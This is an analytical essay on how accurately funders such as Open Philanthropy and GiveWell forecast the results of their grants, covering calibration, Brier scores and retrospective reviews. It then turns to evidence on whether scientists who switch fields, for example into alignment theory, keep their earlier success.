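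## How well grantmakers predict the results of their own grants

A large set of forecasts by a funder's staff might show how well the funder predicts what its grants will achieve, which a few well-known grants can't show. Since 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff have recorded probabilities for events connected with the grants they recommend, such as a grantee hiring enough people. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 of these forecasts and marked 743 as true or false. Overall, the events happened about as often as the staff expected, but the staff were only modestly able to tell which ones would happen. None of the example forecasts that Open Philanthropy published with these results is about whether a theory will prove relevant to its purpose.

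### How staff record and score forecasts

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* says the funder wanted to make explicit the predictions already implicit in its grant decisions and check them later. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, was by then in charge of improving the funder's forecasting. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) acknowledged that the funder was at first simply encouraging forecasts, with little effort to make their accuracy measurable.

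A grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends it, writes an internal case for the grant. The template for this write-up has an optional table for forecasts, each with a probability, an event and a date. The template includes advice to look through the write-up for expectations or worries that could be turned into forecasts. If decision-makers approve the grant, the forecasts go into a database. The same investigator usually scores them later as true, false or not assessed, either while considering a renewal or after the date has passed. The database then produces a chart that compares the investigator's probabilities with what happened.

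In an internal document, Muehlhauser gave several reasons for making and checking numerical forecasts about grants. Checking forecasts may make people more accurate. Numbers are also clearer than words, since "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and writing a forecast down keeps investigators from forgetting what they expected of a grantee. His last reason, which matters most for alignment theory, is that a funder that cannot measure its impact can at least check whether the events it predicted took place. But this check is a good substitute only if those events are related to the impact.

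### Calibration in the 2022 review

In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Javier Prieto (2022) of Open Philanthropy reviewed the results of staff forecasts up to March 16 of that year. Of the 743 events that staff had scored, 382 (about 51%) happened. Prieto sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability and put those on a boundary in the lower group, so a forecast of exactly 90% is in the 80% to 90% group.

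| Probability given | Forecasts scored | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

If the staff had been perfectly calibrated, the share in the last column would match the average probability they gave in each group. Most of the shares come close, and Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated. The clear exception is the top group, where staff were almost certain the events would happen, but only five of eight did.

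Eight forecasts is a small sample, but if each event really had a 95% chance, a result this poor (five or fewer events happening) would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes that the events were independent, and it doesn't account for singling out the worst of ten groups, which makes a poor result more likely. The true rate for such forecasts has a 90% chance of lying between about 35% and 83%, by the method Prieto used for his intervals. Staff were probably overconfident when they felt nearly certain, but the data are too limited to show by how much.

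A reader of the review argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the problem was wider. Events happened more often than staff expected in the two lowest groups, and tended to happen less often than expected in the three highest. Each gap could be chance, but together they suggest that staff push their probabilities too far towards 0% and 100%. Open Philanthropy agreed that this was a good point and ran further checks, which included fitting a straight line through the ten groups. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and the 95% interval for the actual slope ran from 0.772 to 0.996. This is some evidence of mild overconfidence across the whole range.

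The middle of the table is more worrying for a funder choosing between grantees. For forecasts between 50% and 80%, the share of events that happened rises only from 64% to 69%. The three groups in that range contain 324 forecasts, 44% of the total. When an investigator called one event 55% likely and another 75% likely, decision-makers could learn very little from the difference.

### The Brier score and its parts

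Prieto also reported a Brier score, which measures accuracy with a single number. For each forecast, it takes the gap between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It squares each gap and averages the results over all n forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217 on their forecasts, where lower is better and saying 50% every time scores 0.250. Perfect foresight scores 0, and total confidence in the wrong outcome every time scores 1. A forecast of 70%, for example, scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

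That is better than saying 50% every time, but not by much. Prieto showed where the number comes from in slides for a workshop, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), by splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities staff gave to events and the rates at which those events happened. A value of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points, since 0.06² is roughly 0.004. Miscalibration is a fault in the forecasts, so it raises the score.

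If a share b of the events happen, base-rate uncertainty is b × (1 − b), which is about 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250 here. A forecaster who gave the overall rate every time would get this score. To get a lower one, the forecaster needs information about individual events.

Resolution measures how well the staff's forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. It is the average squared difference between the share of events that happened in each group in the table and the overall share, with each group weighted by its number of forecasts. In the 80% to 90% group, the difference is 0.83 − 0.51 = 0.32, and its square is about 0.10. The weighted average across all groups is 0.037. The maximum for events this evenly split is 0.250, so the staff removed about 15% of the uncertainty they started with.

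For comparison, suppose a forecaster could only sort events into two equal piles, and 69% of the events in the first pile happened, compared with 31% in the second. The forecaster's resolution would be 0.19², or about 0.036. A gambler could make money with that ability, but a funder that relied on it to pick out future successes would still be wrong nearly a third of the time.

People can be well calibrated with no resolution. Suppose two investigators each forecast the results of the same 100 grants, of which 50 will succeed. The first gives every grant a 50% chance. This investigator is perfectly calibrated, because half the grants succeed, but has a resolution of zero, because the forecasts give no reason to prefer one grant to another. The second gives 50 grants a 90% chance and the other 50 a 10% chance, and 45 of the first group and 5 of the second succeed. This investigator is also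 perfectly calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.4² = 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

Forecasts of 30% or less made up about a fifth of the forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff but supplied just over half of the resolution. Nearly all the forecasts were about good outcomes, so investigators seem to have been better at recognising long shots than at ranking the outcomes they expected.

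Muehlhauser suggested that people can become calibrated through reflection and training, since calibration mostly requires knowing the limits of one's knowledge. In 2016 he had cited a training company's report that about 80% of its trainees achieved perfect calibration on trivia questions after a few hours. Resolution requires a forecaster to gather information about the particular case. He thought it plausible that expertise in the subject helps most with this, and he warned against assuming that forecasting skill carries over easily between fields.

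This is discouraging for a funder of untested theory. A few hours of training could teach its investigators to say 50% when they would once have said 90%, but no training can teach them to judge which agendas are relevant if nobody knows how to yet.

### How far to trust the scores

The investigators who made the forecasts also scored them, so an investigator may read an ambiguous result generously without noticing. Prieto thought there was no easy alternative, because the investigator is normally the funder's contact with the grantee and may be the only person who can find out what happened. He wrote in his slides that he was very worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. One reader on the forum raised the related concern that an investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to sound confident.

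Staff had also not yet scored 487 of the 1,345 forecasts that were due, often because they were waiting for a renewal decision. Grants that might be renewed are presumably not typical. If staff had scored these 487, the share of events that happened could in principle have been anywhere between 31% and 71%. Staff had set aside another 115 forecasts, some because the wording was too vague and others because checking would take too long.

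Investigators also chose what to forecast. They could improve their scores by choosing easy questions, and one reader suspected that they might feel more comfortable forecasting unimportant details. Another reader pointed out that people may instead choose the questions they are least sure about, which would lower their resolution and make them look less skilled than they are. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. To correct for this, Muehlhauser had recommended in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) comparing forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people on the same questions. For the questions its own staff had answered, Open Philanthropy's review offered no baseline except always saying 50%.

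Forecasters usually do worse on more distant events, but Open Philanthropy's staff did about as well on long forecasts as on short ones. Prieto suggested that staff may avoid questions about distant events that look too hard to predict. About half of the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The relevance of an alignment theory could easily take more than four years to become clear.

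Investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser admitted that most of the questions were imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state exactly, or would take far too much work. A forecast about how many people a grantee will hire is therefore more likely to get a score than one about the importance of its ideas.

The Brier score also barely changes with errors about rare events, which limits its usefulness to a hits-based funder. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of a huge success and an investigator puts it at 2%. On average, this error worsens the score for that forecast by (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064, as much as saying 58% about the toss of a fair coin. But the project is worth five times as much as the investigator believes, which could decide whether it gets a grant. Prieto similarly noted that good foresight is different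 from good decisions, because an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance.

The record of rare events is also small. Staff gave the 44 events in the lowest-probability group an average probability of about 6%, so two or three would be expected to happen, and five did. Staff may have underestimated the chance of these events by a factor of two, but even if their forecasts were well calibrated, five or more would happen about one time in eight.

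The scores also do not measure how well Open Philanthropy chooses among applicants. Staff log their forecasts after decision-makers approve a grant, so nearly all the results come from accepted applicants. An investigator could accurately predict how these grantees will do and still have turned away better applicants.

### Whether better forecasts are worth the effort

Prieto of Open Philanthropy responded reasonably to the complaint about low resolution, arguing that calibration is fairly useful for decisions and probably takes much less work to achieve. To improve resolution, investigators would have to spend far longer on each forecast, and they have many other responsibilities. With a billion dollars to give away and few grantmakers, spending more time on forecasts would leave less time for finding grantees.

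Calibration protects a funder against approving grants that are too unlikely to succeed. Suppose a type of grant is worth making only if it has at least a 60% chance of success, and these grants succeed half the time. Overconfident staff who put the chance at 80% will approve them all. Calibrated staff who can't tell the good ones from the rest will put it at 50% and turn them all down, including the good ones. A funder of untested theory will often have to rank applicants who all pass its threshold, and calibration alone doesn't help with that.

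Prieto also explained why it would be hard to bring in outsiders to write questions, make forecasts or score them. Much of the information is confidential. Outsiders would have to learn the background from the same busy investigators, and they might annoy grantees by pressing them for results. Open Philanthropy was nevertheless trying out some questions suggested by other staff or outsiders in 2022, but it was too early to judge whether this helped. Some staff did not find forecasting valuable because it had little connection with decisions. Prieto wondered whether investigators should make fewer forecasts about single grants and more about broad strategy.

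Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, about the same as Open Philanthropy's staff. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. These scores don't show how much better the staff could do, because the other forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers as news came in, while the staff forecast each question only once. The staff's forecasts did not seem to be getting more accurate over time.

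### Forecasts about opinions

In two of Open Philanthropy's published examples, investigators forecast someone's opinion. In one, an investigator gives a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusts will consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. In the other, an investigator gives an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant. The forecast for CHAI's first grant also depended partly on an opinion, in this case an adviser's view of the center's reputation.

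An investigator can be excellent at these forecasts without knowing whether the research is any good. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants for theory, and the investigator knows its adviser so well that they give a 100% chance of approval to the 60 grants the adviser will like and 0% to the rest. Their Brier score is a perfect 0. Now suppose that 10 of the 100 agendas are relevant to making AI safe, and that the adviser likes 6 of those 10 and 54 of the other 90. The adviser approves of 60% of each group, so approval is no evidence of relevance, and the investigator's perfect score shows only that they understand the adviser.

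Forecasters can also help their own forecasts about renewal come true. An investigator who expects to want a renewal will probably be the person who recommends it. If they still admire the researcher for the same reasons, they will recommend the renewal and score their forecast as correct. The funder could read a long series of such successes as proof of good judgement, even though nobody had learned anything new about the theory. A renewal shows outsiders only what the funder thinks, whereas they could check the predicted eclipse in Goldman's example for themselves.

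Such forecasts still have some value. If an adviser who liked a researcher's plan is disappointed by the results, the investigator's failed forecast records the disappointment and makes it harder to forget. An expert who had no part in the original decision could also read the proofs and provide new evidence about progress. One forum reader suggested that Open Philanthropy score its forecasts about opinions separately from those about events in the world or changes within the grantee's organisation. That would be a simple improvement, but the funder replied that it probably couldn't sort its questions this way at scale.

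Removing questions that depend on opinion would not be enough for theory, because the remaining questions are mostly about activity. At a workshop of the Global Priorities Institute, a research group that studied how to do the most good, Prieto illustrated the process with made-up forecasts about the institute. He gave an 80% chance that it would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers, and a 60% chance that it would publish at least three papers on population ethics in peer-reviewed journals. Anybody could check these forecasts. But if an agent foundations group hired two mathematicians and published three papers, an investigator who had predicted this would earn a good score whether or not the papers mattered.

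### GiveWell's forecasts and lookbacks

GiveWell mostly funds health programmes with strong evidence behind them, so its staff should find prediction easier than a funder of theory would. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts that staff made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. Much as at Open Philanthropy, events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, the forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and 25% of those events happened.

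GiveWell considered its results reasonable but found other lessons more useful. Its researchers and grantees were often too optimistic about how long work would take. Staff had also made forecasts about their own future analyses and then not done the analyses in time. In January 2022, they gave a 60% chance that their estimate of the value of a water treatment programme would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then they had too little new data to update the estimate, so they could not score the forecast. They were also forecasting GiveWell's own later opinion, although data from the programme would eventually help determine that opinion.

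GiveWell has since reviewed whole grants, comparing what it expected with what it now believes happened. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes two of these reviews. For a $17 million grant that paid parents in northern Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated, GiveWell raised its estimate of deaths prevented from 4,300 to 7,900, mainly because the cost per child had fallen from an expected $40 to about $20. For a vitamin A programme in Nigeria, it lowered its estimate of deaths prevented from 2,200 to 450, because new data showed that fewer children lacked the vitamin than it had thought and that more of them would have received supplements anyway.

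These revised figures are still estimates, because nobody can count the deaths a grant prevented. GiveWell also found an error in the first version of its vaccination review less than two weeks after publishing it, and corrected the results. But the revisions came largely from facts that did not depend on GiveWell's opinion of its grantees, such as the cost of enrolling a child. Those facts led GiveWell to cut one estimate by almost 80%, even though it had supported that grantee for years and still regarded its programme as one of the best it had found.

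If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or five where researchers have trials, surveys and accounts to work with, a funder should expect larger errors in its estimates of what a theory is worth, and it would be less likely to discover them. In a comment on *Review of Past Grants*, a forum discussion of a grant for a video game, one writer said that analysis with GiveWell's rigour does not exist for work on the long-term future. The writer advised donors who want that rigour to choose health charities, but predicted that those donors would do far less good. This is the usual hits-based argument, and it may be right, but it gives donors no way to check the prediction.

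### Looking back at speculative grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to review speculative grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made at least two years earlier, in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and judged the other 23 mainly by searching for public information.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
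|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. The top two rows contain about 41% of the money but 48% of the grants, so his figure is closer to the share of money. He found the result a little disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The table can't confirm that, because a success rate doesn't show whether any of the grants were hits. A hits-based fund that succeeds with 5% of its grants could have one hit that justifies all its spending, even if a fund that succeeds with 40% has none.

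The six grants with very little information make up more than a third of the money. Sempere first assumed they had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six had succeeded, the share of successful grants would rise from 48% to 74%.

In one of Sempere's two public examples, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Before the grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, and this remained uncertain.

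Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This is direct but fairly weak evidence that a track record in the same task predicts success. He gave no figures for the difference, and with only 23 grants, a few cases could have created it. His method may also have exaggerated it, because people with a history of public work are easier to find through an online search. The observation is also of little use for predicting how well a researcher who is famous for one kind of work will do at another.

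Other funders have also struggled to judge results. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects grantees' own accounts of their progress, with comments from the blogger who ran the programme. One grant paid for a survey about trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The grantees published their paper as planned, but the blogger could not tell whether it would change anyone's mind. Another grant funded an attempt to make human egg and sperm cells in the laboratory. The only evaluator the blogger trusted to understand the grantee's report had recently started a competing company, so he could only hope that the results were good. A funder that relies on one expert to choose a grant may have nobody else who can judge the results.

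### What has happened since 2022

Open Philanthropy appears not to have published overall scores for its forecasts since its 2022 review. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced that a new team would run the funder's internal forecasting and that this part of its work would be less public. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its fund for forecasting projects on March 30, 2026, but its grantmakers still often make forecasts about their grants.

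Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) presents the funder's track record as a short list of its biggest wins, including over 100,000 lives saved through health grants and the early growth of the field of AI safety. These wins are impressive, and a hits-based funder can reasonably judge itself partly by them. But scored forecasts could also show how many other grants staff were equally excited about at the time, which a list of wins leaves out. The lack of newer scores matters more as the funder gives more money. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

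The old scores may also be weak evidence about the people who make decisions today. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, and several of its longest-serving specialists in AI strategy had left the year before. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, its outgoing team wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so they did not want to hand its name to a new team. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, agreed in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not use its assessment of the old fund to judge the new one. The new fund has promised quarterly reports with some assessment of impact, which could give donors a new record to judge.

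GiveWell has continued its reviews, and its staff discussed four of them in a webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). They said that, as far as they knew, other funders very rarely compare expected and actual results this systematically.

### A more useful test

A funder would need separate results for theory grants to find out whether its trust in theorists is justified, because an overall average could hide very poor results for theory. Suppose 20 of Open Philanthropy's 743 scored forecasts had been about theory, and that they scored 0.40 instead of a much better 0.20. The overall score would be worse by only about 0.005.

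Calculating separate results requires a fair number of forecasts. If an investigator gives each of 20 independent events a 70% chance, between 10 and 18 could happen by luck even if the estimates are right. Open Philanthropy's write-ups each contained three to eight forecasts, so its four grants to MIRI would have produced between 12 and 32. That is too few to judge one investigator, but a funder could pool results from many theory grants over several years. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, although only some were for theory.

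The same questions should apply to every theory grant, and someone other than the investigator should choose them before the money is paid. They might include whether the researcher proves a result they named in advance, whether a group independent of the grantee uses that result within three years, and whether the theory correctly predicts something about a trained AI system that simpler methods do not. Fixed questions would prevent investigators from avoiding the hard ones and let the funder compare grants. Some good research would do badly because it changed direction for good reasons, so the funder should treat the answers as evidence about its forecasts, not as targets for grantees.

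People outside the funder should then score the answers without seeing the probabilities. To address Prieto's valid objections about cost and confidentiality, the funder could choose a random sample of 50 theory forecasts each year and ask a few mathematicians to score them under a confidentiality agreement. Outside forecasters could also provide a baseline. GiveWell (2025) showed that a funder can organise this when it collected forecasts for its own work from 11 outside experts, 25 professional forecasters and members of the public.

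A funder could separate the value of reputation from the value of knowing the plan by comparing two groups of forecasters. The baseline group would see the research proposal and the usual success rate for similar grants, while the second group would also see the researcher's record and the advisers' opinions. If the second group were better at distinguishing likely outcomes from unlikely ones on a fixed set of questions, the extra information would deserve some trust. If it were only more confident, its calibration would be worse and the funder would have a reason to rely less on reputation. The funder could also follow some of the applicants it rejected to find out whether the people it trusted did better.

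A funder could run such a test within a few years, which is less time than Open Philanthropy spent supporting MIRI after promising in 2016 to reassess it. The results would mostly measure progress, because few theories will have faced a real test of relevance by then. The question about trained AI systems comes closest to testing relevance, but many theorists would object that their work is about machines that do not exist yet. Before making a grant, the funder could ask those theorists to name the earliest observation that would count against their agenda, and then have its investigators forecast whether that observation will occur.

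## Whether past achievement predicts success after a change of field

Scored forecasts about theory grants are scarce, but publication records show how established scientists usually fare when they take up a new subject. Within one field, past work predicts later citations fairly well, though it doesn't predict when a scientist's best paper will come. The further a paper is from a scientist's earlier work, the less likely it is to become highly cited. There is much less evidence on whether a strong record still distinguishes good researchers from ordinary ones after they change fields, which funders also need to know.

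### Prediction within a field

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

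Although the timing was random, some physicists' papers consistently did better than others'. The researchers modelled this with a simple product:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is the luck of each project, which follows the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a fixed number for each scientist. The estimate of Q comes from averaging the natural logarithms of the citation counts of a scientist's papers, subtracting the average logarithm of p (0.92), and taking the exponential of the result. A physicist whose papers have a geometric mean of 10 citations therefore has a Q of 10/e^0.92, or about 4.

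Q was stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the two halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did.

Even so, a single paper's citations depend mostly on luck. In the fitted model, the logarithm of p has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21. Since the two are uncorrelated, differences between scientists account for only 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variation between papers. A reputation that rests on one famous result is therefore weak evidence of a high Q. If a funder knows only that a physicist wrote one paper with ten times the typical number of citations, the best estimate under the model is that the physicist's Q is about 1.5 times the typical value (10^0.18). If 20 papers average ten times the typical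 number, the estimate rises to about 6.6 times.

Sinatra and colleagues acknowledged that Q might partly reflect a scientist's education, institution or field rather than ability, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers a rival explanation in which scientists copy many of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Its model can produce authors with many highly cited papers without assuming any difference in talent. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) adds that social influence decoupled success from quality in experiments with cultural markets. Past citations may therefore predict future citations partly because reputation persists.

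The physicists in the main sample had also survived for decades in academia. Prediction is harder for people who are just starting. *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013) tested an earlier model of the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. The model worked reasonably well up to about six years ahead when the data mixed scientists of all ages, but much worse for young scientists alone. Part of its success came from the fact that an h-index never falls. *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (2013) found that similar models did poorly when they had to predict only the increase in h-index within each age group. A funder considering someone fresh from a doctorate, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with Adam Shimi, therefore has little record to extrapolate from, whether or not such a record carries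 over to a new field.

Reading the proposal can help funders predict a project's success. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score research proposals. The agency funded 137,215 grants between 1980 and 2008. Among those that the same panel considered in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. The difference was 15.2% after adjustment for the applicant's earlier publications and citations, and 14.8% after further adjustment for experience, previous grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. Most of what the scores predicted therefore could not have been learned from the applicant's curriculum vitae.

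The scores were especially informative about the best results: a score one standard deviation worse went with 22.1% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. In about 1% of grants, the agency had funded a proposal despite a very poor score, and these did better than expected from their scores, which gives some support to funders who trust their staff to overrule reviewers. But the data include only funded proposals, so they can't show how many excellent ones the panels turned down. The panels also worked in medical fields, where reviewers get feedback that untested theory doesn't provide.

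### The pivot penalty

A much larger study examines what happens when researchers move away from what they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the size of each move by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author's papers cited over the previous three years. They called the move a pivot and gave it a value from 0 to 1:

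pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The lists a and b give the number of references to each journal in the earlier papers and in the new one, respectively. Suppose a logician's earlier papers cite a logic journal 30 times and a computer science journal 40 times, and the new paper cites the computer science journal 3 times and a machine learning journal 4 times. Only the computer science journal is on both lists, so a · b is 40 × 3 = 120. The lengths of the lists, as vectors, are √(30² + 40²) = 50 and √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the pivot is 1 − 120/250 = 0.52. The pivot would be 0 if the new paper had cited the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it had cited none of them. For a paper with several authors, the researchers averaged the authors' pivots.

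They applied this to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The penalty also appeared when they measured success in other ways.

| Measure of success | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a hit | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Average citations, compared with the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
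| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
| Preprints published within five years | Nearly all | About two-thirds |

The last row suggests that the hit rates understate the penalty, because they include only published work. If two-thirds of the largest pivots are published and 2.2% of those become hits, then about 1.5% of all such projects become hits, a fifth of the rate for the smallest pivots.

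Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 93.5% of 153 fields, and in most fields this relationship has grown stronger over time. Inventors who moved further also produced patents with a lower market value, estimated from how the owner's share price reacted on the day the patent was issued. This is useful evidence because investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known in the right academic circles.

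Averages across millions of papers could still mislead if the people who move tend to be less successful already. The researchers therefore compared each scientist's papers with that scientist's other papers, which removes any fixed difference in talent or institution. The gap in hit rates, measured in percentage points, was smaller in this comparison, but the penalty remained. The smaller gap is the better guide for someone deciding whether to change subject, because the larger one partly reflects differences between scientists who move and those who don't.

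A hits-based funder might accept a lower average if outsiders occasionally had enormous successes. Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots to the tenth with the largest, at thresholds from the top 10% by citations to the top 0.1%. Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as common above these thresholds, and their advantage was greater at the higher ones. Rare but enormous successes among outsiders would have produced the opposite pattern, so this is strong evidence against them, at least for successes that show up as citations. However, the top 0.1% contains about 25,800 of the 25.8 million papers, and the successes that Karnofsky hoped for, such as the Green Revolution, are much rarer than that.

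Large pivots tended to be original, in that they cited journals that scientists seldom cite together. But they lacked a base of familiar pairings, and earlier research had found that high-impact papers usually have both familiar and unusual ones. An outsider's unusual idea may do better when it is combined with good knowledge of the field.

### Retractions and COVID-19

Scientists choose when to move, and some move because their old work is going badly, so their impact might have fallen even if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that push people out of a line of research for reasons unrelated to their own performance.

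When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who were building on it have a reason to change direction. The researchers took 13,455 retracted papers and identified 164,988 scientists who had cited one of them before the retraction but had not written it. They compared these scientists with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year and who published at a similar rate. For example, if the hit rate fell from 6% to 5% among the affected scientists and from 6% to 5.8% among the others, the researchers would attribute the extra drop of 0.8 percentage points to the retraction. After the retractions, the affected scientists made larger pivots and their hit rate fell relative to the comparison group. The main results concern the 18,505 scientists who had cited a retracted paper at least twice and so presumably relied on it more.

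This is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation, but a retraction may also harm scientists who stay where they are. It can ruin half-finished projects or make other people distrust the whole topic. A scientist who has just lost the foundation of their research may also choose a new problem in a hurry, whereas a theorist who leaves a successful career for alignment is usually moving towards a problem they find important.

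The COVID-19 pandemic drew people to a problem in this way. The researchers found about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020, by authors from a wide range of fields. The papers were too new to judge by their own citations, so the researchers used how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. Again, larger pivots led to less success. In 83% of fields, the scientists who took up COVID-19 had a stronger citation record than those who didn't, so the penalty was not confined to people with weak records.

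Larger pivots went with lower impact in only 59.5% of 111 fields among COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% of fields among other papers from 2020. If pivots made no difference, chance alone would give about 50%. Some of the weakness of the link in COVID-19 papers must be noise, since a field needed only 20 papers to be included. But a weak link is also what one would expect in a subject so new that almost nobody had a head start, and in that respect COVID-19 research resembles the early years of alignment theory more closely than the other research in the data does.

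### Lost reputation or missing knowledge

How a funder should respond to the penalty depends on its cause. A scientist who changes fields leaves behind specialised knowledge, as well as colleagues, editors and readers who know their name. If the new work is just as good but fewer people notice it, a funder that can recognise good work has an opportunity to support undervalued research. If the work is worse, the funder should lower its expectations. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a *Nature* editorial argued that science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields. Better rewards would help more if newcomers' work is judged unfairly than if newcomers don't yet know enough.

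*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023, from people who had hardly any reputation yet. About 38.5% of the applicants wanted to change subject. After adjustment for grades, test scores and other characteristics, an average-sized change lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Students who changed subject and enrolled also took longer to graduate, and an average-sized change lowered their rate of graduating at any given time by 10.7%.

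The slower graduation suggests that missing knowledge explains some of the disadvantage of changing field, because these students were too junior to have built a reputation elsewhere. Yet they published about as much as the others and were cited about as often, possibly because they had caught up by the time they published. They were no more likely to be in the top 20% for citations in their year, so there was no sign that a greater chance of major success offset the disadvantage, though the top 20% is too broad a group to reveal very rare hits.

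In the study, having a referee who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. The estimate was not statistically significant with the main measure of distance, but it was with two alternatives. Such a reference may have been evidence that the applicant already knew something about the subject, or it may simply have reassured the committee. The result shows that committees responded to these references, but not whether the students who had them did better later.

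Hill and colleagues checked whether favourable circumstances could remove the penalty for established scientists. It appeared among older and younger researchers, in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and with and without a grant. It also remained after they adjusted for many of these factors together, including the authors' previous impact. According to the study's published summary, the penalty was present regardless of productivity. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact overall, so a newcomer may still gain by working with insiders. The grant result is weaker evidence about hits-based funding than it seems, because most grants support work close to what the researcher was already doing, and a grant in the data need not come from a funder that had searched for somebody exceptional.

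The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data and broad scope of an earlier version of the study. The evaluator thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results. The evaluator also questioned using journals instead of fields to measure distance.

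The supplementary analyses answer part of this. The penalty was similar whether the researchers counted citations over two, five or ten years, and it remained when they used 154 fields of research instead of journals. The point about benefits is harder to answer. If a physicist brings a useful method into biology and biologists then apply it better, much of the credit may go to the biologists' papers, so the physicist's pivot could look mediocre in the data even if it was worth a great deal to science.

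### Studies that favour some changes of topic

Other research on changing topics has more mixed results. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each and used shared references to sort each physicist's papers into topics. Physicists who switched topics often had fewer citations per paper than others at every stage of their careers. They also published less than others early in their careers, but more later on.

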